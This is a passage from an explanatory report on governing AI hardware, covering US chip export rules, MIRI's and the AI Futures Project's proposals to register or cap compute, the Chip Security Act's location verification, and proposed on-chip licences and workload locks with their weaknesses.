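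The November rule also formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but exempted private users and individual gaming cards, according to heise online's *USA wants to heavily regulate the global AI market*. The older system of country groups now applies again. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to many others that raise security or missile-proliferation concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempts American companies operating there.

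For an exporter selling to a civilian buyer in China, the rules now treat Nvidia's products roughly as follows:

| Product | Treatment |
|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | No licence under the AI-chip limits |
| RTX 5090 | A licence, or the NAC exception if the government does not object |
| H200 | A licence, which the bureau considers case by case under the January conditions |
| B300 | A licence, which the bureau will normally refuse |

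The B300, one of Nvidia's newer data-centre chips, scores about 60,000 TPP. The main threshold has stayed at 4,800 since 2022, so it now falls within the range of gaming cards, far below the best AI chips. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, scored less than half the threshold. The RTX 5080 scores 75% of it, and a successor one-third faster would need a licence or an exception to be exported to China. The bureau could raise the threshold, as the government did for home computers in 2000, but that would also free today's RTX 5090, which companies already put into AI servers.

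## Proposals to register or cap privately owned hardware

Export rules do not limit how many graphics cards an American may keep at home. Two detailed proposals, neither of which is law, would have governments also track AI chips inside the United States and China. One of them would cap the computing power that anyone can hold outside a monitored building.

MIRI published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecast *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Both proposals would begin with a deal between the United States and China, and both concentrate on data centres. They differ in how they would treat people who own gaming cards or powerful desktops.

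### MIRI's limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would found and lead a coalition of countries. A technical body would write the detailed rules, and either the United States or China could veto them.

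The agreement would treat training runs according to their size:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval in advance, inspectors would monitor the run, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal. For further training of a model that already exists, the ban would start at 10^23.

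The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run used nearly ten times as much computation. Even Qwen2.5-14B, which fits on a gaming card, used 1.6 times as much. Their owners could keep using both models, because the agreement permits models that predate it.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of limits. It says that limiting what models can do would be preferable, but a developer can only test that after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence, so the paper compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also predicts that the agreement will take a year or two to come into force, by which time better training methods will allow 10^24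 FLOP to produce a better model than it does now.

The lower limit would let inspectors check that developers of medium-sized models were not using newly invented methods. MIRI set it high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, which seems true of today's hardware. One RTX 5090 would have to run continuously for about four years to reach the limit of 10^22 operations. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes less than a thousandth of that.

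### Sixteen H100s

Inspectors cannot check a training run on chips they do not know about. The agreement therefore includes a limit on hardware. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. In terms of TPP, the score that US export rules use, the limit is:

16 × 15,840 = 253,440

Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if their owner has networked them to work on a job together, or if the connections between the machines that hold them carry more than 25 gigabits (about 3 GB) per second in total. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so home computers would not become a regulated cluster just by being online. An H200's link to neighbouring chips is nearly 300 times as fast as the threshold.

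The number 16 is a compromise between several aims. Running 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for a ban. An owner just under the hardware limit could therefore train a model that legally required monitoring, but would find it impractical to train a banned one. MIRI says a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might attract attention.

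The agreement's threshold of sixteen H100s is also meant to leave ordinary people alone. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a government could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that searches could become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that nobody could reliably monitor clusters of 16. Scher and colleagues still say the limit might have to fall to eight, though they treat all their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

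### What would happen to the owners

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and officials would update it at least every 90 days. One of the agreement's appendices instead allows countries until the second year to register clusters of about 16 H100s, presumably because such clusters would need that long to complete a banned training run.

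Owners would keep legal title to their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and accept monitoring. A university or small company might have to move its chips to a larger facility and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way. Governments could also buy the chips or offer owners cheap electricity. A broken chip would remain subject to the controls until officials certified its destruction, in case someone repaired it.

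People with smaller groups of chips could keep them at home. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power. By TPP, an RTX 5090 is worth 0.42 of an H100, so an order would need to include at least three cards to count. The draft does not require governments to register every such sale, although it mentions this as a stricter option.

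Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a lower limit, eight H100s, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* confirms the figure and describes making it illegal for individuals to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. The page acknowledges that something would be lost, but argues that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects, while one set too high would kill everyone. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the limit.

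That reasoning depends on accepting that a small private cluster might help to cause human extinction. Even then, it would support a limit of four chips, or one, just as well as eight. The case for stopping at eight or sixteen has to rest on the drawbacks of a lower limit, including the number of people affected and the searches needed to find them.

### The memory limit

On 9 April 2026, MIRI announced a second limit on hardware. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extended the rules to any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total in 16 H100s, to make secret training runs more expensive and easier to detect.

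It isn't clear which memory counts. The new definition refers to "accelerator memory", but the announcement also describes it as high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type stacked beside data-centre chips. Gaming cards and Mac Studios use other types, so if only high-bandwidth memory counted, no number of RTX 5090s would reach the memory limit. The definition is broader and would presumably be the binding text, so the calculations below count all the memory an AI chip uses.

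### How many machines reach the limits

For the RTX 5090, the two limits are close together:

- speed: 253,440 ÷ 6,704 = 37.8, so the 38th card exceeds the limit
- memory: 1,280 ÷ 32 = 40, so 40 cards reach the limit and the 41st exceeds it

The speed limit therefore applies first. At $7,000 each, 38 cards would cost about $266,000. They would draw about 22 kilowatts, not counting the computers around them.

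The table gives the number of machines that would exceed each limit. The scores for the RTX PRO 6000 and Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop are based on Nvidia's advertised 4-bit speeds, halved because those speeds assume the chips skip zeros. The last column assumes that the book's limit of eight H100s can be converted to TPP, because the book's website does not say how to count other chips.

| Machine | Exceeds the agreement's speed limit | Exceeds its memory limit | Exceeds eight H100s by speed |
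|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 41 | 19 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | 32 | 14 | 16 |
| DGX Spark (128 GB) | 127 | 11 | 64 |
| H200 (141 GB) | 17 | 10 | 9 |

The memory limit makes no difference to someone buying RTX 5090s, but it more than halves the number of workstation cards a person could keep. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000s would cost about $224,000. A server with eight of them, enough to run GLM-5.2, would remain legal.

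High-memory desktops would probably count too. Five Mac Studios with 256 GB each total exactly 1,280 GB, so a sixth would exceed the limit. This assumes that the technical body would classify Apple's processors as AI chips and count all of their shared memory, but the definition doesn't settle either point.

On that reading, it would be legal to own two Mac Studios, which can hold GLM-5.2, but not six, which can hold Kimi K3. These desktops are slow at arithmetic and poorly suited to training a large model. A rule meant to prevent secret training would therefore apply to someone who only wanted to run a published model, which the agreement otherwise allows.

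The speed limit is also harsher on gaming cards than on data-centre chips, because TPP counts the RTX 5090's fastest 16-bit mode, but developers usually train models in a slower, more accurate one. In that mode, 38 RTX 5090s do the work of about eight H100s, although their combined TPP equals that of about 16.

Hardly any household would reach these numbers, but a business might. The draft gives three H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. If being in one building is enough, a games café with 71 computers containing RTX 5080s would exceed the limit on computing speed. The usual remedy would not work, because customers could not easily play on machines in a distant data centre. The technical body could add an exemption, but the published definition has none.

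### Which chips are AI chips?

Scher and colleagues write that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips". Their definition covers specialised chips designed mainly for AI, and may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Their limit on clusters avoids the need to draw that line by measuring computing power. The rules apply to any group of chips that exceeds the limit and that someone could configure to train or run AI.

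Other parts of the agreement depend on the definition of an AI chip. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory until a declared facility installed it. Read literally, this would rule out selling a new AI chip to someone at home. The exemption for small owners would protect people who already have RTX 5090s, but whether anyone could buy another would depend on whether the technical body classified the card as an AI chip. The coalition's leaders could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year.

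According to one paper, inspectors could recognise current AI chips by features such as a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The RTX 5090 has the circuits but not the high-bandwidth memory. Officials could cite its memory as a reason to exempt it, or its speed, which is already too high for unrestricted export to China, as a reason to include it.

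Some rules would reach far beyond AI. The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better, a technology that manufacturers introduced around 2011. That includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Members could trade these chips freely with each other but would need authorisation to sell them to countries outside the agreement. The paper also concedes that the draft's definition of AI may be too broad and needs refinement to exclude harmless software such as spell-checkers.

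### Why the limit might have to fall

Opponents of registration often warn that a rule for data centres will eventually cover home computers. In this case the authors have the same worry. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, and the hardware limit would have to keep pace:

- today: 16 H100s
- after one year: 5.3
- after two years: 1.8
- after three years: 0.6

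At that rate, the limit would fall to a single RTX 5090 after about three years and four months. Scher and colleagues accept that a regime without draconian checks could last only a few years under such a trend. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a faster decline.

MIRI's solution is to restrict research, since the limit can stay where it is if nobody develops better training methods. The restrictions would cover methods that greatly reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose AI, as well as work on faster or more efficient AI chips. If the technical body treated gaming cards as AI chips, this could prevent Nvidia from developing a faster successor to the RTX 5090. MIRI hopes the restrictions would have a negligible effect outside AI, but that would be hard to achieve with gaming cards, since games rely on the same matrix circuits.

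The agreement would also let the head of the technical body lower the cluster limit immediately for 30 days in an emergency. After that, both the United States and China would have to approve the change. This would stop officials from steadily tightening the rules on their own, but hardware owners would have no vote.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project also wants to slow the development of superintelligence, but would let AI companies keep making progress under joint American and Chinese supervision. In its scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results, as Rodriguez and Cox explain in summarizing an interview about the plan.

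Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, describes the chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories that make AI chips and companies that buy them, such as Google, would register with their government and accept inspections. The buyers would need further permission to resell the chips. Data centres would also register and would have to be very secure against cyberattacks. Those that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they had declared. Eventually either government would be able to halt the chips remotely.

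The plan relies on AI chips being concentrated in a few places. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by finding the data centres and following customer records for the rest. However, project members disagreed about how to model secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

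A person with a laptop or phone would not need to register it. According to Alexander, the project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. He thinks the Chinese government might just be able to organise this, but not in secret.

That margin could shrink if factories made many more consumer devices. The plan suggests two possible responses if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could introduce a cap-and-trade system, which sets a total and lets companies trade shares of it. Or manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, if that proves possible. Combining the two would cap ordinary chips and leave redesigned ones unlimited. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could make this happen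 sooner.

Alexander says buyers would still not need a licence under this system. They would pay what amounts to a tax on each device, until redesigned chips made the tax unnecessary. This is milder than a limit on ownership, but it would affect everyone who buys a computer, whereas MIRI's cluster limit would affect almost nobody.

The estimate of 5–10% is a poor guide to the fastest consumer hardware. The world has several billion phones and computers, so 5% of them is at least a hundred million machines. But about 145,000 RTX 5090s could do the arithmetic for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, though they lack the fast links. A large frontier run might need ten or a hundred times as much computation, but it would still need far fewer of these cards than average devices. Counting computing power would be more sensible than counting devices, because a government that watched total production might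 overlook a surge in high-end gaming cards, and one that capped total production would burden phone buyers for little benefit.

The estimate will also change as training methods improve. Plan A includes measures to slow that improvement, but it would require AI companies to publish the research behind their models so that many companies can catch up with the leader. Anyone trying to train a model with less hardware could also use the published methods, so this requirement may make consumer chips matter sooner.

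### The comparison with controlled medicines

Several critics called Plan A's chip rules an Orwellian dystopia or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the United States already regulates potentially addictive medicines, such as Xanax and Adderall, in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also show that they are secure, and they enter each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can see. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the system hasn't made the country a police state. Alexander argues that chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them.

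He acknowledges that the medicine rules don't work smoothly. Doctors and patients fill in extra forms, patients miss prescriptions when something goes wrong, and severe shortages occasionally occur. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th, and that it might raise chip prices by a few percent. A chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile, and the AI model Claude Fable put it at the 60th.

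The comparison is a good answer to the claim that chip registration requires a surveillance state. Governments inspect many kinds of factory without watching everyone's homes, and Plan A's first set of rules applies to large companies. But the comparison is less reassuring for people who want to own AI hardware. Under the medicine rules, a patient needs a doctor's permission and the sale goes on record. If governments later applied the same rules to gaming cards, home users would also need permission to buy one, and the sale would go on record. Unlike medicine, which is used up, a card lasts for years and may have several owners, so a register would have to follow it through second-hand sales.

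Much therefore depends on whether the rules stay limited to data-centre chips. Alexander reasons that any device costing less than about $40,000, the price of an H100, does not contain one. This test works for laptops and phones, but the RTX 5090 also costs less and has 42% of the H100's TPP. Alexander also says that the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by 30% a year. At that rate, the H100's speed would cost $7,000, the present price of an RTX 5090, in about five years. The recent rise in the price of gaming cards shows that such trends can reverse, but a definition that seems to exclude home users now may not do so for long.

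One reader of Astral Codex Ten said they would buy AI chips for home use if the price were anywhere near affordable. Another reader defended the plan, arguing that it would restrict consumer devices only after explosive growth in their computing power, and that this growth should be obvious from economic data. That gives people some warning, but the plan lets governments decide when growth has become dangerous.

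Alexander also argues that the critics are inconsistent, because the export rule of January 2026 already imposes comparable checks and he knows of no critic of Plan A who objected to it. That rule differs somewhat from Plan A because it concerns sales of certain fast chips to China and Macau. An American company that buys chips to use in the United States does not have to meet the rule's conditions, but it would have to register under Plan A.

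Home users might lose more from the plan's ban on new open-weight models. After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training them. Nobody would search private computers for old models, but owners would have no new ones to download, and home computers would become less useful compared with cloud services. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom but suggests it may be small, because companies may stop giving models away once training them costs billions of dollars. He also worries that a government might adopt the ban without the parts of Plan A meant to spread power more widely.

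Neither group expects quick success. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Plan A's scenario assumes that its ideas will remain outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. Alexander thinks this answers people who say the restrictions are premature, since governments would adopt them only when the danger was clearer. But factories will keep making chips in the meantime, so under both plans governments will have more of them to find.

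## Controls built into the chip

A register of chips goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chip without telling the registrar. Engineers have proposed building controls into the chip itself. It could reply to messages in a way that shows roughly where it is, run only with a current licence, or slow down when it detects a forbidden kind of work. Only the first is close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States.

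### Measuring how far away a chip is

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. Satellite navigation is a poor way to track a chip because it works badly indoors and an owner can feed the receiver false signals.

A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a new random number each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it and sends back the signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and records how long the exchange took.

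Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance to the chip = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cable detours, network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all slow the reply. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer without a faster connection. Radio and laser links through the air are faster than fibre, so building one could raise the 1,000 km limit to about 1,500 km.

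The landmark's location determines how useful this is. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a landmark there in 10 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so with a landmark there, only a reply in under 2 milliseconds would rule out the mainland. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

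CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, claims that chips can be located to within about 50 miles, or 80 km. That requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the margin of error. This accuracy may be possible if there is a landmark in the same city and the chip signs very quickly. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* reports that the former engineer Tim Fist expected country-level accuracy, which seems more realistic for most places.

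A slow reply does not show where the chip is, because it could come from Shanghai or from Singapore over a congested network. A fast reply does not show what the chip is computing, where it will be tomorrow, or who is using it, since a Chinese company could be renting it over the internet. The test also locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from near the landmark.

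When a chip fails the test, it keeps working, and the manufacturer or the government has to investigate. The burden on honest owners is fairly light, since they need only a connection to the landmark, some administration and less privacy about where the hardware is. Data centres that stay off the internet for security would need inspections instead. The test would suit home users less well, because a gamer who has a satellite connection or unplugs the computer for a month would be hard to tell from a smuggler.

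### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips, mainly to catch smuggling to China. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

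| | Original bill, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported products need | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that reliably shows whether the product has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Deadline after the bill becomes law | 180 days | One year |
| Export categories | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related categories |
| Limited to data-centre products? | No | Yes |
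| RTX 5090 sold abroad | Covered | Exempt |

On the US export-control list, category 3A090 covers AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Categories ending in "z" cover other products that meet the same thresholds, such as some with encryption features.

The RTX 5090 gaming card is fast enough to fall into the AI-chip categories, so the original bill would have required location checks even on a card sold to a gamer in Germany. The June version exempts products that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" and does not apply to any chip inside the United States. But foreign companies could fill servers with RTX 5090s without tracking them, because the exemption uses much the same data-centre test as the export rules. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in both workstation and server editions, and the bill would probably cover only the server edition.

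Exporters might not have to add anything to the chip, because the June text also accepts periodic inspections, or regular confirmation from an American-headquartered company that it still controls all the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which methods to require and could vary them by region. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. This is a fair criticism, since an operator who knows the date can prepare for the auditors.

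The department could keep a register of covered data-centre chips abroad, recording where each one is and who is using it. It could also require companies to report whenever a check fails to rule out that a chip has been diverted. CAIS Action Fund says companies would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but the June text would allow a stricter rule.

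In return, the department would have to consider looser export rules for chips that carry these mechanisms. CAIS Action Fund argues that this would help American companies, because the government could allow more sales to countries where it now fears smuggling. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology made a similar argument in a letter supporting the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The bill might also bring these six companies more business.

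The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill's text, released on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. It would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the final Act keeps the June deadlines and becomes law in December 2026, the tracking rules will be due by December 2027.

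### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, said in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that the group, which includes Nvidia, could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

That November, however, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act and used to design chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could carry out the measures. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked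 for confirmation.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and says that working prototypes exist on H100s. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, can also help establish which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require its customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the tool. Faisal reports that the software can track chips for US government audits.

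Basic location checks therefore look feasible. The trade group's doubts are more convincing about checks that must resist a well-funded smuggler who has the chip in a workshop. The bill's backers accept that limit, and a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office says that "no tool is foolproof". The June amendment also weakens the industry's objection, because exporters might be able to use inspections and the Act could not be read as requiring location checks that need new hardware.

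### A licence the chip needs in order to run

A location check can only reveal that a chip is missing, but requiring a signed licence could stop the chip from working even if nobody knew where it was.

In one possible design, the factory gives each chip an identity number and stores the licensing body's public key in memory that the owner cannot change. The owner applies for a licence. If the licensing body agrees, it writes a short message that identifies the chip and sets how much work the chip may do, then signs the message with its secret key. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is for that chip, and that the licence has not been used before. If all three checks pass, the chip runs and counts down its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or drops to a low speed.

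The allowance could be a number of operations instead of a period of time, because a chip with no outside connection has no reliable source for the date. An H100 running at its peak for 30 days performs about 990 trillion operations per second × 2.6 million seconds = 2.6 × 10^21 operations, so a monthly licence might allow that many. An owner who used the chip half the time would need a new licence every two months. The owner could load the licence from a memory stick, so the data centre would not need an internet connection.

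Some of the technology already exists in Nvidia's modern GPUs, which load certain built-in software only if it carries the company's signature. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Newsroom America reports that he now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Whether gaming cards would need these licences depends on how the bill defines "advanced".

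The licensing body's secret key would be an obvious target, because anyone who copied it could issue licences for every smuggled chip. An attacker who blocked renewals could shut down data centres that had done nothing wrong, much as Sastry and colleagues feared a criminal might do with a kill switch. The licensing body could split the key among several organisations so that stealing one part would not be enough to issue licences, but all or most of them would then have to take part in each renewal.

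Even without an attack, honest owners would depend on the licensing body for as long as they kept their chips. A foreign company planning a billion-dollar data centre would have to consider whether a future American president might refuse to renew its licences. Routine mistakes would also disrupt training. If one monthly renewal in a thousand went wrong, a cluster of 20,000 chips would lose 20 a month, and a missing chip can hold up a job that needs all of them to stay synchronised.

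The burden would be heavier for gaming cards. A card can last ten years and pass through several owners, each of whom would need the licensing body to keep supporting an old product. An export-only system could avoid most of this burden by giving cards sold in the United States a permanent licence, but smugglers would then buy their cards there.

### Locks on particular workloads

A workload lock would let a chip run most programs but slow or stop forbidden ones. The chip, or the software that controls it, would measure which instructions the chip runs and how data moves through memory and between chips, and compare these measurements with the pattern of forbidden work. Honest owners would have to accept monitoring of everything the chip does, along with occasional slowdowns when the lock wrongly flagged a permitted program.

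The most useful distinction for AI policy would be between training and inference, because a government could then let people run published models but prevent them from making new ones. Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so the lock could not just block that operation and would have to detect training by other signs.

Unlike inference, training changes a model's parameters, and a person could easily tell which of the two a program does by reading it. But the chip handles parameters as unlabeled numbers entering and leaving memory, like any other data. Writing new numbers to memory isn't a reliable sign of training either, because inference also writes many, including its record of the conversation.

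Another possible sign is how much arithmetic the chip does each time it reads the parameters. Training involves far more than running a chatbot for one user. But serving hundreds of customers at once also involves a lot, and so does processing a long document for a single user.

Traffic between chips is a better clue to whether they are training a model. When several groups of chips each train a copy of the same model, they have to combine their proposed changes after every batch of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per change, each copy produces 140 GB of changes per batch. Inference usually sends far less between chips. This difference could help inspectors recognise a large training run in a data centre, but a person training a small model on one gaming card produces no such traffic.

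Some training also consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the best ones. Writing the answers is inference, and it can take much of the computing time. Conversely, some games have a lighting feature that trains small networks during play, and a lock that stopped all training would break it.

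Even a fairly accurate lock would mostly interrupt people who are using their chips legally. Suppose a million owners each use their gaming card for two hours a day, and one hour in 10,000 is forbidden training. That makes 200 forbidden hours a day out of two million. If the lock classifies 99% of hours correctly, it stops 198 of the forbidden hours but also interrupts about 20,000 hours of legal use, so more than 99% of its interruptions are mistakes.

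The original Chip Security Act would have required a study of "workload verification methods" and of ways to alter illegally acquired chips. The June version mentions neither. Plan A's idea of consumer chips that cannot train AI would be difficult to carry out because, like workload verification, it requires the chip to recognise what it is computing. Limiting the speed of links between groups of chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023, is more practical because it does not require this.

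### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried a workload lock on gaming cards. In early 2021 gamers were struggling to find graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners' computers made enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle and earned a reward for each correct one. When Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 that February, it set the card to detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, while games ran normally. Nvidia sold separate cards to miners.

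Mining was much easier to limit than AI training. Every Ethereum miner used the same published method, which repeatedly read small pieces of a multi-gigabyte table in an unpredictable order. Games rarely do this. Nvidia also controlled the chip, its built-in software and the driver (the program a computer uses to operate the card). The company said these three checked one another to stop owners from removing the limit.

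Some owners were nevertheless mining at full speed within a month. Nvidia introduced a stronger version on other cards in May 2021, and miners reached full speed on those about a year later. The limit may have discouraged some miners, but gaming cards remained scarce and expensive through 2021. It stopped mattering in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining.

This is a bad precedent for a lock meant to stop individuals from training or running AI models. The company that designed the card could not permanently block one well-defined program, and AI is a far vaguer target. The result is less discouraging for export controls, because the stronger limit lasted about a year, and a year's delay could matter to a government trying to stay ahead of a rival. But a rival state could spend far more on defeating a lock than cryptocurrency miners did.

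### Backdoors and the Clipper chip

Critics of controls built into chips often cite the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls, but two government agencies each held part of a copy of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen. Security experts and privacy campaigners objected that this deliberate weakness, or backdoor, would also attract criminals and spies. In 1994 the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but prevent the government from listening. The administration abandoned the plan within a few years.

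Opponents of the Chip Security Act say it would be a mistake for the government to require a security feature that serves the government more than the chip's owner. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Act could create new vulnerabilities in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chips' locations, but warns that a mandate would make American technology look as though Washington controlled it.

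CAIS Action Fund replies that location verification can run in software, cannot read a customer's data and would operate openly, whereas Clipper relied on special hardware and a secret encryption method. This rebuts much of the comparison, because a leaked location is far less harmful than a leaked conversation. The reply is weaker for signed licences, which would not expose data either but would let someone other than the owner stop the chip.

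Supporters also overstate the Act's protection against such a power. CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it relies on says only that nothing in the Act may be read as directing the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). This does not clearly stop the department from choosing to require one, and the June version also preserves its other powers under export law. A direct ban would be easy to write and would better address the critics' concerns.

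In August 2025, Nvidia summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the owner's control, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia does not regard software features that the customer controls as backdoors, so its support for Fleet Intelligence is consistent with its objection to kill switches. However, a customer who must install the software to buy chips has less control over it than the word "optional" suggests.

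China's government objects to tracking as well as to kill switches. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a data-centre chip with reduced performance that Nvidia made for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. The regulator published no technical evidence of one, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards its own chips. Still, companies in China, and in any country that might one day fall out with the United States, have good reason to avoid hardware that an American official could switch off.

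## How well hardware controls hold: stockpiles, smuggling, rental and distributed training

Most of these locks do not exist yet, so the evidence on hardware controls comes mainly from export rules. Chinese companies have obtained smuggled chips that were restricted and rented others abroad. They could also stockpile gaming cards, and developers anywhere could try to train models on scattered machines connected over the internet instead of in a data centre.

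### Stockpiling gaming cards

IAPS simulated what would happen up to 2035 if Chinese buyers acquired as many high-end consumer GPUs as they could for use in data centres. It studied three scenarios:

- Baseline: the buyers import cards legally, but avoid provoking stricter rules. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chip making largely succeeded and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
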